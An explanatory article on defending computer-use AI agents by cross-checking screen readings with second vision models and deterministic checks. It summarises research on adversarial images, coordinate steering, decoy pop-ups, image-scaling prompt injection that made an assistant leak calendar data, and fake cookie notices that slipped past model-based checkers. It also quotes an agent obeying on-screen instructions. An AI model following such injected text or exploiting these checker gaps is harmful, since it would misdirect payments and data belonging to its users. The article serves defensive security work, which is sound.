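# Cross-checking what an AI agent sees: second vision models and deterministic checks before acting

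## How an AI agent reads a screen and how that reading can be attacked

In AI agent security, cross-checking means getting a second account of what is on a computer screen before an agent acts on the first. These agents operate ordinary software on a person's behalf by taking in a picture of the screen, choosing a next step, and moving the mouse or typing. Most of them depend on a vision-language model, a neural network that accepts images and text and produces text. A *reading* is anything a model or program reports about the screen, such as a price, a button label or the position of a search box. The *first reader* is the model whose reading the agent would act on if nothing checked it. A cross-check adds a *checker*, which may be a second model or a fixed program such as a text recogniser, and the checker's result decides whether the action goes ahead.

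Cross-checking exists because attackers can corrupt an agent's first reading of the screen. An agent that misreads a page may buy the wrong product, or press a checkout button when its user only wanted to change a quantity. No later step will catch the error, because the software that performs the click does not examine the page. A manipulation that makes the agent misread the screen is called a *perceptual attack*. A second reading protects much less against attacks that display text the agent reads correctly but should ignore.

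### From screenshot to click

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for screen control by its Claude models, describes a loop of screenshots and actions. If a user asks an agent to order two of an item instead of one, the application running the agent captures the display and sends the image to the model with the request. The model must then turn a description such as "the quantity field" into a position on the screen, which is called *grounding*. It returns a structured command for a left click at a pair of coordinates. The application performs the click, captures the screen again and sends the new image to the model. The cycle repeats until the model requests no further action. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Google's documentation describe the same loop.

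A command like click(450, 320) means a click 450 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 320 down from the top. That point may be a quantity field on one page and a "Pay now" button on another, and scrolling can change what is there on a single page. Because the command doesn't name its target, a filter that inspects only the command can't tell what the click would do. Anthropic defines coordinates in the pixels of the screenshot that the model received, so an application that shrinks its screenshots has to scale the coordinates back up before it clicks.

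Some agents let the model choose an element by its label instead of giving coordinates. They either draw numbered tags over the clickable elements, a technique called Set-of-Mark, or provide a written list of elements. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the process in such agents into four stages. First, the agent assembles a screenshot and a list of candidate elements. Second, the model writes an answer, such as "Click [21]" with the explanation that this item matches the request. Third, a program extracts the command and discards the explanation. Fourth, the browser clicks whichever element has label 21 at that moment. Like a coordinate, a label doesn't identify an element on its own, because the same number can refer to a different product after a page of search results is reordered.

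### Pixels, the DOM and the accessibility tree

An agent can learn about a page from three sources, and each of them has gaps.

Pixels show roughly what a person would see, and they are available for any program that draws on a screen. They omit whatever the program does not draw, such as the address behind a link, the effect of a button, or the part of the page below the visible area. Small text may also be illegible in a reduced picture of the whole display, which is why Anthropic provides a zoom action. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns pictured text into characters, which gives a checker exact strings to compare, but the output does not show whether a string came from a button, an advertisement, or the packaging in a product photo.

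The DOM, or document object model, is the browser's structured record of the elements on a page. It stores link addresses and the text of buttons as characters, so there are no letter shapes to misread. It records a product photo only as a reference to an image file, so any text inside the photo is missing. The record is also bulky. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* that early agents fed a page's raw HTML, the code from which a browser builds the DOM, into a language model, and that redundant and irrelevant material often interfered. They report that agents that look at rendered screenshots perform significantly better. Outside the browser, there is usually no DOM.

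The accessibility tree is a simplified list of interface elements, with their roles and names, made for assistive software such as screen readers. It is shorter than the DOM and exists for many desktop programs. It leaves out appearance and represents a picture only by its alternative text, which the page's creator can leave blank or make false. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, report that support for the tree is poor in general computer use and that processing it for several running applications takes a long time.

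Developers can give an agent more than one source of information about the screen. OpenAI, for example, offers one toolset for screenshots and mouse actions and another for reading a page's text and using its controls. Having two sources is not enough for a cross-check, because the same model still decides which one to use.

### Five kinds of manipulation

Attacks on what an agent sees differ most usefully by what the attacker controls.

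| What the attacker controls | What happens | Does the model misread? |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes in an uploaded image | The page looks normal to a person, but the model picks the attacker's item | Yes |
| Fake interface elements | A decoy icon or button draws the click | Often; some decoys work through their wording instead |
| Visible text that gives instructions | The model reads the words correctly and obeys them | No |
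| The screenshot, altered on its way to the model | The model describes a picture that differs from the real screen | Yes |
| The page, changed after the reading | The click lands on something new | No; the reading was right but is out of date |

A second reading helps mainly with the rows marked "yes". If an attacker has swapped the pictures of two buttons, or made a price look lower to the model than it is, a checker that sees the screen correctly will disagree with the first reader, which signals a problem. If the page contains a sentence telling the agent to click somewhere, two accurate readers will both report that sentence, and their agreement doesn't show whether the agent should obey it.

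When the screenshot itself has been altered, how much a checker helps depends on where it gets its image. A checker given the same altered file starts from the same false image, but one that takes its own screenshot or reads the DOM does not.

A page can change after the agent reads it. Claude can return several actions in one response, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot, and the application runs them in order without Claude checking the screen in between. Because a batch can finish a multistep operation within one turn, Anthropic advises developers who ask a human to confirm consequential actions to do so before each action. The same applies to automatic checks, since an attacker could change the page in any gap between the check and the click.

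### Uploaded images that redirect a web agent

The study by Han and colleagues, from October 2026, provides the most detailed evidence for the uploaded-image attack. The attacker resembles an ordinary seller on a marketplace. During the attack, they control one picture, such as a product thumbnail or a profile photo, but cannot edit the page, add text, see the user's request or predict where on the page the picture will appear. Beforehand, they have complete access to the agent's code and the internals of its model, which they use to compute the changes to the picture. This *white-box* access is realistic only for agents that run on openly published models.

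The researchers tested the attack on two general web agents, SeeAct and WebVoyager, using 13 public websites for shopping, accommodation, home services and tutoring. They ran each agent with five open models: MiniCPM-o, Phi-3-Vision, Qwen2-VL and two versions of LLaVA. They also tested two other agent configurations, both using CogVLM, in VisualWebArena, a sandbox with an imitation shop. For the real sites, they replaced one image inside a browser they controlled and uploaded nothing to the sites themselves. They kept only 2,250 tasks in which the agent, without the attack, succeeded and chose something other than the attacker's item, so every successful attack changed the agent's decision.

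The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended wrong action, was 90.0% for SeeAct and 85.4% for WebVoyager. In the sandbox it was 96.2% when the agent received a screenshot plus the accessibility tree and 95.8% when it received numbered tags, so the structured list gave no protection. Han and colleagues explain that these agents still rely on the screenshot to choose between similar items, and the altered picture influences that choice. In full runs, SeeAct usually did not correct a wrong selection later, and 86.9% of the attacks ended in the corresponding purchase, booking or choice of provider.

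The attack's success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points on three of the four types of site when the page differed from those used to prepare the image. Home services sites were consistently harder to attack, with success rates of 69.0% to 80.1% under SeeAct, depending on the model. Their listings tend to have smaller thumbnails, and users often ask for an attribute such as experience, so the image has less influence on the agent's choice.

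Some of these figures differ greatly from earlier ones, partly because the studies count success differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues built Chameleon, an attack for a similar attacker, an ordinary user who uploads an image without knowing what will surround it. In their tests, it made agents output a command to visit a malicious address in an average of 16.6% of cases with Qwen2-VL and 50.1% with LLaVA-1.5. Han and colleagues adapted Chameleon to their setting and counted only clicks that the browser carried out on the attacker's item. They measured an average success rate of 17.4% for Chameleon and 91.9% for their own method.

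Three existing defences barely reduced the attack's success rate. It was 86.5% with a detector of malicious instructions in page text, and 91.9% with a tool that rates the risk of a proposed action, the same as with no defence. The third defence, the closest to a cross-check, captions the images on the page independently and compares the captions with the agent's interpretation. The attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time, probably because the altered picture only has to make the model choose a lamp, not describe it as something else. A checker can therefore confirm the description of every item on a page and still miss that the agent picked the wrong one.

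The main limitation of these results is the choice of target models. All were open models with 4 to 34 billion parameters, well behind the strongest commercial systems of 2026, and the attacker had access to each model's internals. *Transfer*, the success of an attack built against one model on a different model, ranged from 81.2% to 93.5% for successor versions and variants that largely share the same image-processing parts, but only from 4.5% to 23.8% for unrelated designs. Even in unrelated designs, the altered images raised the probability that the model assigned to the attacker's command, though usually not enough to change the click.

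### Altered screenshots and coordinates

*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, August 2026) describes an attack on the coordinates that grounding models output. The models it studies write each coordinate as text, one digit at a time, and a program then converts the digits into a position. On the 0 to 1000 scale these models use, changing 450 to 550 moves the click by a tenth of the screen's width, while changing it to 451 hardly moves it at all. An attack that concentrates on the leading digits therefore moves the click a long way with a small error in the model's output. In one example, a click meant for a quantity field lands on the checkout button.

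Here the attacker can make slight changes anywhere in the screenshot and again has white-box access to the model. In practice, the attacker would have to alter the screenshot before it reaches the model or control everything the page displays, so the experiment fits the "altered screenshot" row of the table better than the uploaded-image row. Ran and Zhao attacked two open models with 7 billion parameters each, OS-Atlas and UGround, on ScreenSpot-v2, a collection of 1,272 grounding tasks from desktop, web and mobile screens. They counted only tasks that a model solved on the unaltered screenshot.

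Attacks meant only to move the click off the correct element succeeded in 75.1% of cases on OS-Atlas and 72.9% on UGround. Attacks meant to move it onto a specific element the attacker chose succeeded less often, in 44.9% and 62.7% of cases. Every wrong answer was a well-formed coordinate, so a program that checks only whether the output is a valid click would have accepted them all.

This attack was more fragile than the one on web agents. Steered clicks transferred between the two models in only 3.4% of cases in one direction and 8.7% in the other. Compressing or slightly blurring the screenshot before the model saw it cut steered clicks to between 2.3% and 4.6%, but lowered ordinary grounding accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. In the web-agent study, compressing the product images left 75.2% of attacks working. But Ran and Zhao did not let the attacker prepare for compression or blur,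 and an attacker who knew about the defence might do better. They also tested only two models on one benchmark of single clicks, which is little evidence of how often a complete task would go wrong.

### Decoy icons and pop-ups

An attacker can mislead an agent through what appears on its screen, without access to the model's internals. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added ordinary, harmless-looking icons to screenshots, without covering the correct element or copying it too closely. Another model proposed what to add and where, and kept the additions that pulled clicks furthest off target. The 19 models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model. It was the most robust in the main comparison, but still missed the correct element in about 22% of cases when the attacker had up to five rounds with three proposals each. The rate was 7% after one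 round, and roughly 3% when icons were placed at random. The icons contain no instructions to obey, so an agent that clicks the wrong one has misread the screen.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up attacks by drawing clickable boxes on the screen. Each box carried a short phrase echoing the user's task, an instruction to click at a given place, and a fake "OK" button. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded, on 50 easy tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld and 72 from the web benchmark VisualWebArena. The agents clicked the pop-up in 80% to 100% of the steps where one appeared in the desktop tasks, and in 62% to 78% in the web tasks. In these tests, the attacker knew the user's request. When the attacker instead guessed the phrase from the rest of the screen, the rates fell to between 8% and 54%.

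Agents clicked on pop-ups of the same kind with no text in them in only 0% to 3.7% of steps. The wording made the agents click, and the explanations they wrote before acting support this. One agent noted that "The instruction on the page says to click on element [4]" and then clicked it. In a hand count of successful attacks on OSWorld, about nine in ten explanations mentioned the position or tag that the pop-up had named. These agents read the screen accurately but treated a stranger's text as part of the task. A checker asked only to read the pop-up would return the same words, so it would not catch this mistake.

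Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. A stricter prompt, which also told them to ignore any clicking instructions on the screen, lowered the rate for screenshot-only agents on OSWorld from 93.3% to 52.0%. The models have changed since, and Anthropic now trains Claude to resist such instructions and runs classifiers over the screenshots to flag them. Its documentation still warns that text on a webpage or inside an image may override what the user asked for.

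## What a cross-check compares and when it stops an action

A cross-check has four parts: two readings of the screen, a shared form that makes them comparable, a rule for what counts as disagreement, and a response to disagreement. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice for $48.00. The first reader misreads the total as $480.00, and the agent prepares to pay that amount. A checker also reads the invoice and reports $48.00. A short program converts both reports to numbers, applies the rule that they must match to the cent, and finds that they don't. It holds the payment, then either cancels it, requests new readings, or asks the user.

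### The four outcomes

If both readers correctly report $48.00, the payment goes ahead. If one reports $48.00 and the other $480.00, the check stops the payment, although the comparison doesn't reveal which reader is wrong. The check has prevented an overpayment if the first reader is wrong, but it has raised a *false alarm*, stopping a legitimate action, if the checker is wrong. The payment also stops if both are wrong but disagree, for instance with readings of $480.00 and $43.00. An error gets through without warning only when both readers report the same wrong amount. If both report $480.00, the agent overpays by $432.

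The rate of silent errors is the first reader's error rate multiplied by the probability that the checker repeats a given error. If the first reader misreads 2 invoices in 100 and the checker repeats a tenth of those mistakes, 2 wrong payments in every 1,000 go through. The checker's overall error rate doesn't show how often it repeats the first reader's mistakes. A checker that misreads only 1 invoice in 100 could still repeat half of them if the same doctored images mislead both readers.

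A price can be wrong in many ways, so two unrelated mistakes seldom produce the same figure. An attack that scrambles readings will usually trigger the check, so to get past it the attacker has to make both readers report the same false amount. A yes-or-no question gives much less protection because it has only one wrong answer. If one reader misreads a total as $480.00 and the other misreads it as $950.00, both return "no" when asked whether it is under $100, and the check misses both mistakes.

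### Putting readings into a comparable form

Prices are easy to compare because a program can reduce each one to a currency and a number. "$48.00", "48 USD" and "US$48" then become identical, and testing them for equality is a *deterministic check*, a comparison by fixed rules that gives the same result for the same input. But a program that converts prices by deleting punctuation would turn both "$48.00" and "$4,800" into 4800, and the check would miss a hundredfold error.

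A comparison of screen positions needs some tolerance because two models locating the same "Pay" button will rarely choose the same pixel. A program can set a maximum distance between the two points, but a limit large enough for a wide button may also accept points on two different small buttons. Checking whether both points fall inside the same element is more reliable, if the program has an accurate record of where the elements are.

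Page summaries are much harder to compare. One reader might write "A web-hosting bill due on Friday" and another "The supplier is asking for $48". Both may be accurate, but each omits what the other includes. A fixed program can't tell by matching words whether an omission counts as a disagreement, so designers tend to give that decision to another language model.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) use a model to compare screen descriptions in CaMeL-NOVA, a computer-use agent that completes its plan before looking at the screen. One function takes descriptions of the expected and observed screens and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, which helps the agent choose its next step. The function does not compare two independent readings of the screen, but the same technique could compare summaries of such readings. The judgement then depends on another fallible model, and misleading content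 on the page can influence the result through the descriptions that model receives.

Narrower questions avoid most of this trouble. A checker can report the amount, payee and account number as separate fields for a program to compare exactly. This protects only the chosen fields. If the check covers only the amount, an agent can pass it and still send $48.00 to an attacker's account. The caption check that Han and colleagues tested had a similar gap. A useful comparison has to include whatever the action depends on, which for a click is the element under the pointer.

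### Blind re-reading and review

In a *blind re-reading*, the checker sees the screen but not the first reader's answer. It gets a question such as "What is the total due?", and a program compares the two answers. In a *review*, the checker sees the first answer and judges whether it is acceptable. Its question might be "The agent read the total as $480.00 and intends to pay it. Is that correct?"

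A review needs no separate comparison program, because the checker makes the comparison itself. This suits answers written in prose, and the checker can assess whether an action fits the user's instruction as well as whether a figure is correct. CaMeL-NOVA can use two checkers that each perform a review. One receives the DOM, the proposed click coordinates and the original instruction. The other receives the screenshot, the first reader's output and the instruction.

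The drawback of a review is that the checker also reads the first reader's answer. An attacker who can shape that answer may be able to make it persuasive, and Foerster and colleagues built an attack that gives the wrong click a plausible justification. A blind re-reading avoids this problem because the checker never sees the first answer, though a manipulated picture can still mislead the checker directly. Three blind readings also produce three values that can be put to a vote, whereas three reviewers can reject $480.00 without establishing that the right amount is $48.00.

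Some checks don't look at the screen. Foerster and colleagues added one that compares the first reader's written reasoning with the instruction it received and withholds the coordinates if the two don't match. Such a check would catch a reader that returned the due date when asked for the invoice total, but not one that returned the wrong total.

### Veto, unanimity and majority voting

With more than one checker, the designer must decide how many objections it takes to stop an action. A *veto rule* stops the action if any checker objects, while a more permissive rule stops it only if all of them do. Majority voting gives every reader, including the first, an equal vote and uses the answer most of them give. The table applies these rules to the $48.00 invoice, with a first reader and two checkers that read it blind.

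| First reader | Checker A | Checker B | Any objection stops it | Both checkers must object | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $480 | $48 | $48 | Stops | Stops | Pays $48 |
| $480 | $480 | $48 | Stops | Pays $480 | Pays $480 |
| $480 | $48 | $43 | Stops | Stops | No majority; stops |
| $48 | $48 | $480 | Stops (false alarm) | Pays $48 | Pays $48 |
| $48 | $480 | $480 | Stops (false alarm) | Stops (false alarm) | Pays $480 |
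| $480 | $480 | $480 | Pays $480 | Pays $480 | Pays $480 |

The veto rule makes it hardest to get a wrong payment through, because the attacker must steer all three readers to the same amount. It is also the easiest rule to disrupt, since anyone who can confuse one reader can stop the agent from working. If both checkers must object to stop a payment, the attacker needs to fool only the first reader and one checker. Majority voting can correct a mistake and continue, but it is the only one of these rules under which the checkers can turn a correct payment into a wrong one, as the fifth row shows.

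Letting any one checker veto an action makes most sense when the checkers look for different problems. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes a guard with two channels. One examines the image of the click target, and the other examines the agent's reasoning about the action. The guard blocks the click if either channel indicates risk. Requiring both to indicate risk would miss many dangerous clicks, because the agent may give an innocent explanation for clicking a dangerous button or click an ordinary-looking button for a harmful purpose. In the paper's tests, the combined guard consistently did better than either channel alone.

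Voting suits readers that answer the same question. With more than three readers, designers can also use *consensus voting*, which accepts the largest group of matching answers even if it is less than half of the total. *Software reliability through fault-avoidance and fault-tolerance* compares several voting schemes on twenty independently developed versions of one piece of software and finds consensus voting usually preferable to simple majority voting. Those versions had accidental faults, however. When an attacker chooses the false answer, accepting less than a majority means they have to fool fewer readers, so consensus voting is a poor choice for approving payments.

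### Stopping, retrying or asking the user

CaMeL-NOVA has the strictest response, halting the run if any checker detects a possible attack and giving the user a record of what happened. This prevents the suspicious action but can leave a task half finished, for example with a form filled in but no payment made.

Retrying helps when the cause of the disagreement is temporary, such as a page that was still loading. It does little if both readers look at the same picture again, and it gives an attack more chances to succeed. Suppose a manipulated invoice gets past a check in 10% of attempts. If the agent tries up to three times and pays as soon as the readings agree, the chance of a wrong payment rises to about 27%, assuming the attempts are independent. Limiting retries reduces this risk, as does requiring the agent to act on the current screen rather than an earlier reading.

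Asking the user brings in someone who knows what the invoice should cost. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, doubts that approval prompts work well, because people who must approve everything learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. A cross-check asks only when readings disagree, so it interrupts less often than an assistant that asks before every action, but frequent false alarms would lead to the same habit. A prompt such as "One reading is $48.00 and another is $480.00", shown beside the relevant part of the screen, gives the user something to check, which "Pay this invoice?" does not.

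### Another model, another image or another source

A cross-check only works if the checker doesn't repeat the first reader's mistake, so its reading has to differ in a way that makes a repeat less likely. The designer can change the model, the image or the source of information.

The idea of using a different model comes from *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis described in 1978. Developers separately write several versions of a program to do the same job. The versions run in parallel on identical inputs, and a voter takes the majority result. Foerster and colleagues trace their checkers to this method. The nearest equivalent is a second vision model that reads the same screenshot, which helps most against pixel changes computed for the first model. The method's value depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested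 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Changing the image applies *data diversity*, which Ammann and Knight (1986) proposed in *Data Diversity* as a complement to N-version programming. They reasoned that faulty software often fails only on particular inputs and that many inputs can be written in another form without changing their meaning, so a system can run one program on several equivalent versions of the input. They called converting an input this way *data re-expression*. An agent might enlarge the invoice, crop it differently or shift it by a few pixels, then ask the same model for the total again.

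*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report to NASA that includes the data diversity paper, describes an early experiment. The test programs processed lists of radar points and contained known faults. The researchers moved each point to a random place on a small circle around its original position, assuming that radar data is imprecise anyway, and ran the program again. They tried radii of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, with coordinates from –40 to 40, and found that larger movements were more likely to avoid the failure. The faults also differed widely. At a radius of 0.01, one fault rarely caused a second failure, while another often did.

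Their model of retries shows why this variation matters. If the program fails on the original input with probability *p*, and fails again on each re-expressed input with probability *Q*, the probability that every attempt has failed after *n* retries is *p* × *Q*ⁿ. If *p* is 1% and *Q* is always 0.5, three retries reduce the failure rate to 0.125%. But if half the failures always recur and the other half never do, the average value of *Q* is still 0.5, yet the failure rate stays at 0.5% however many retries the system makes. Retries therefore help only with errors that some transformation removes. An attacker who expects the invoice to be resized or shifted will try to produce errors that survive those changes.

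The formula also assumes a perfect test for recognising a wrong result, which a screen agent normally lacks. The agent doesn't know that the invoice is for $48.00 and can only notice that its readings differ. Transforming the input too much can also change its meaning. Moving a radar point slightly is safe, but shrinking an invoice may erase the decimal point.

Changing the source gives the checker information that didn't come through the first reader's image. It can take its own screenshot, read the DOM or consult a stored copy of the invoice. The separate screenshot has an old precedent in a proposal by Shepherd, Martin and Morris, mentioned in Knight's report, to have two program versions read adjacent frames of live data instead of the same frame, in the hope that they wouldn't fail together. If the checker takes its screenshot a moment later, it can sometimes detect that the page has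 changed.

The DOM helps when an attacker controls pixels but not the page itself, as in the uploaded-image attack by Han and colleagues. If the invoice total is ordinary text on such a page, the DOM still contains $48.00 even if the image misleads the first reader. If the invoice is a scanned image, the DOM has no total to compare. An attacker who controls the page can also write a false total into the DOM.

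### How resizing can change what a reader sees

Two readers can receive different content from the same image file. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, demonstrates pictures that look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions once software has shrunk them. Many AI services shrink large images before passing them to a model. The software calculates each pixel of the small image from several pixels of the large one, giving some more weight than others. An attacker can change the pixels with the most weight so that text appears in the small image but isn't visible in the original.

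In one demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The assistant was connected to the automation service Zapier with a default configuration that automatically approved every tool call. The hidden text caused the assistant to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. Trail of Bits reproduced the problem in Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, among others. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so a person checking the screen would not have seen what the model received.

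These tests used uploaded images containing hidden instructions, not false prices or an agent's own screenshots, but the same mismatch could affect an invoice that shows $48.00 at full size and $480.00 after shrinking. A checker that read the full-size image would disagree with a first reader that received the shrunken one. If both received the same shrunken file, even two models from different companies would agree on the wrong amount. A designer therefore has to know at what point the two readers' image processing diverges, as well as which models do the reading. The abstract of a follow-up talk at Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extends the concern to dithering and other processing steps.

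Using different shrinking methods gives some protection, because each common method requires a different attack and software libraries implement the methods differently. But Trail of Bits advises against looking for the least vulnerable method. It recommends limiting the size of uploads so that images don't need shrinking, and otherwise showing the user the exact image the model receives. It also recommends always requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

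### Self-checks, injection detectors and the Dual LLM pattern

Asking a model whether it is sure of its answer usually adds little as a cross-check. The same model looks at the same image, often with its earlier answer still in the conversation, so whatever caused the mistake is still present. Repetition can help with faults that depend on chance. Knight cites faults in a commercial system that sometimes disappeared when it processed the same input again, because events happened to occur in a different order. A manipulated picture is still there on the second run. Using the same model again is more useful if the second image is different.

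An injection detector looks for text meant to give the agent orders. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes detectors that examine content, guards that examine proposed actions, and prompts that tell the agent to ignore injected instructions. If a detector raises an alarm or a guard blocks an action, the run ends before the action takes place. A cross-check also intervenes before the action, but it tests whether a reading is correct rather than whether content is hostile. A picture that makes $48.00 look like $480.00 may contain no instruction for a detector to find.

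The *Dual LLM pattern*, which Willison proposed in 2023, also uses two models but doesn't compare their readings. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted content without access to tools. Ordinary software called the controller passes material between them. To pay the invoice, the privileged model would request the total, the quarantined model would extract it, and the controller would store the result under a name such as $VAR2. The privileged model would then order a payment of $VAR2 without seeing its value.

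This separation keeps a malicious sentence in the invoice away from the model that chooses actions, but it doesn't catch a misread total. If the quarantined model reports $480.00, the controller pays $480.00, because only one model has read the invoice. Foerster and colleagues distinguish *control flow*, meaning which actions can run and in what order, from *data flow*, meaning the values those actions use. The pattern protects control flow, but a false value can still change the amount of a payment, the position of a click or the choice between two branches of a plan.

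Google DeepMind's CaMeL, on which CaMeL-NOVA builds, was designed partly to fix a flaw in the original pattern. Willison explains that CaMeL turns the user's request into program-like steps and checks that data goes only where it should. A rule in such a system could block payments that exceed $100 or go to an unapproved account, but it would still allow an overpayment to the right supplier within that limit. Such rules are also hard to apply to agents that work through the screen, because a click command doesn't specify its target. Foerster and colleagues therefore combined the two defences, using the separation to restrict which actions the agent could take and the checkers to verify what it had read.

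## Asking a second vision-language model

A second vision-language model is the most flexible kind of checker. It accepts the same screenshots as the first model and answers questions in ordinary language, so it can judge a pop-up or a button as well as a price. Foerster and colleagues tested such checks by adding two model-based checkers to their agent, CaMeL-NOVA, and attacking it. At best, the checkers flagged about half of the fake cookie notices. They also stopped about a fifth of ordinary tasks and let through a wrong click that came with a plausible explanation.

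### A plan fixed in advance

CaMeL-NOVA's planning model writes a complete program for the task in advance, and an isolated vision model answers the program's queries about the screen. In the checker experiment, the planner was GPT-5 and the vision model, which is the first reader in this system, was UI-TARS-1.5-7B. This is an open model with 7 billion parameters that the researchers ran on their own machines.

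One test task was to browse the natural products database on drugs.com. GPT-5's program first requests a short description of the screen and compares it with three guesses: a website is open, the desktop is showing, or the browser is on an empty search page. It closes any cookie notice, then follows the branch for the guess that fits. If a website is open, it finds the site's search box, types a query and checks whether the results are relevant. If they aren't, it searches the wider web. To click something, the program passes a description of the element to a function named *find*, and UI-TARS returns the coordinates.

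The planner can't revise the program once it is running, so the program has to cover every foreseeable situation. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half of their steps never ran. Fixing the plan in advance also made the agent less capable. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, it completed only 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude had completed as an ordinary agent, even with five attempts at each.

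In return, text on a page can't add an action, such as sending an email, that the plan doesn't contain.

### Branch steering

The program still depends on the vision model's output. Foerster and colleagues use the term *branch steering* for attacks in which a false reading sends the program down a harmful branch that the plan permits. For example, a plan may include a step that clicks "Accept" on a cookie notice. If an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, UI-TARS may return the advertisement's position. The agent then opens the attacker's website with a click that the plan allows.

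The harm an attacker can do depends on what the plan already contains. Sending the agent to the wrong website takes one false answer to *find*. To divert a payment, the attacker needs a user who is logged in and whose task already involves paying someone. Foerster and colleagues estimate that the attacker would also have to corrupt at least two readings consistently, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button. Making the agent overpay the right supplier could be easier, since it takes only one false reading of the total.

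The attacker in these experiments controls part of a page, such as an advertisement or a forum post, but can't reach the planner. They know the user's task and the functions available to the program, and they can roughly predict the plan. This assumes a lot of knowledge about someone else's agent, but cookie notices make the assumption more realistic, because nearly every browsing plan has to deal with them early on and the planner's instructions include a standard routine for doing so.

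CaMeL-NOVA guards against failed clicks by comparing the screen before and after each action. If nothing changed, the program can try again. The comparison doesn't help against branch steering, because a click on the wrong element usually changes the screen too.

### The DOM checker and the screenshot reviewer

Both added checkers review UI-TARS's output, and both are told which element it was asked to find. Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the proposed click against the DOM for signs that the click would land on something else, such as a transparent overlay or an advertisement. GPT-5 compares the screenshot with UI-TARS's full output, including its written reasoning, and looks for mismatches between them or anything odd in the screenshot.

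Foerster and colleagues first tested Haiku alone, which they call DOM Consistency, and then Haiku and GPT-5 together, which they call Multi-Modal Consensus. Either checker can halt the run. The three models come from different developers because an attack computed for one vision model rarely works on an unrelated one.

Both checks are less strict than their names suggest. The DOM check is not deterministic, because it relies on Haiku, a language model, to read a long page record and form an overall judgement. That judgement may differ from one run to the next, and text in the record can mislead the model. In the consensus check, GPT-5 decides whether the answer from UI-TARS looks acceptable. It doesn't locate the element itself and compare positions, so the two models don't vote.

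The researchers instructed both checkers to look for fake notices in advertising banners, so the results show how the checkers performed against an attack named in their instructions.

### Fake cookie notices

The first attack placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. When the program queried UI-TARS for the cookie notice, the model returned the position of the fake one. The researchers used two common advertising formats, which differ in how much of the page the advertiser controls.

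In a static banner, the advertiser supplies only an image and a link. The page's DOM still contains the word "Advertisement" for that area, so Haiku had evidence that a click meant for a cookie notice would land on an advertisement. In an HTML5 banner, the advertiser also supplies page code. Haiku received a version of the DOM that listed only the page's innermost elements. In that version, the text of the fake cookie notice replaced the advertisement label, so Haiku's only description of the area came from the attacker.

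GPT-5 could still see the HTML5 banner in the screenshot. Foerster and colleagues note that a person can plainly see the fake notice is inside an advertisement, but they found it hard to write instructions that made the model catch fake notices without also flagging genuine ones.

| Arrangement | Attack | Attacks flagged | Ordinary tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku with the DOM | Fake notice in a static banner | 6 of 10 (31% to 83%) | 4 of 17 (10% to 47%) |
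| Haiku with the DOM, plus GPT-5 with the screenshot | Fake notice in an HTML5 banner | 5 of 10 (24% to 76%) | 3 of 17 (6% to 41%) |

The brackets contain 95% intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples. They show the range of underlying rates that would fit such small counts. The true uncertainty is larger because the ten runs in each row repeated one attack with different random seeds, so they give little indication of how the checkers would handle a fake login box or a fake software update.

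The table doesn't show which arrangement is better. Each was tested against a different attack, and the HTML5 banner was chosen for the second row because it defeats the DOM check. Even on identical attacks, ten runs would be too few to distinguish 60% from 50%.

The researchers also built longer versions of the attack. Advertising networks usually verify where a banner links, which blocks direct links to malicious pages. The longer versions first send the agent to a harmless website with laxer verification, where a second fake notice leads to the malicious page. This works if the plan checks for cookie notices on at least two pages. Each check applies to whatever is on the screen at that moment, so the program doesn't detect that the agent has left the intended site.

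### How many attacks the checkers detected

Foerster and colleagues present the 6 and the 5 as true positives, meaning attacks that the check correctly flagged. But according to their appendix, some attacks failed because GPT-5 had written a plan that handled cookies in an unexpected way, for example by searching the page's elements for a button that accepts them. An advertiser who can supply only an image can't create a button, so the search found nothing and the attack failed without any click for Haiku to judge.

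The share of real detections could therefore be much lower than 60%. If three of the six static-banner attacks failed for this reason, Haiku caught 3 of the 7 that reached it, or 43%. If all six did, it caught none of the remaining four. The appendix gives some support for a low figure, because it describes the attack as 100% successful whenever the plan's cookie routine closely resembled the expected one. But the main text reports that the advertisement label lets the DOM check block static banners. The counts aren't enough to tell which account is closer to the truth. Running the same ten plans with the checkers switched off would settle this by showing how many attacks fail without them.

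The missing button can't explain the five failures with HTML5 banners, because an advertiser who writes page code can include a button. Other differences between plans might explain some of those failures.

The failed attacks do point to a simpler defence. If a program asks for a button, rather than for anything resembling a cookie notice, a static banner is less likely to interfere. Foerster and colleagues suggest exploring narrower requests like this in future work. They wouldn't stop an attacker who can add real buttons.

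### Stops on ordinary tasks

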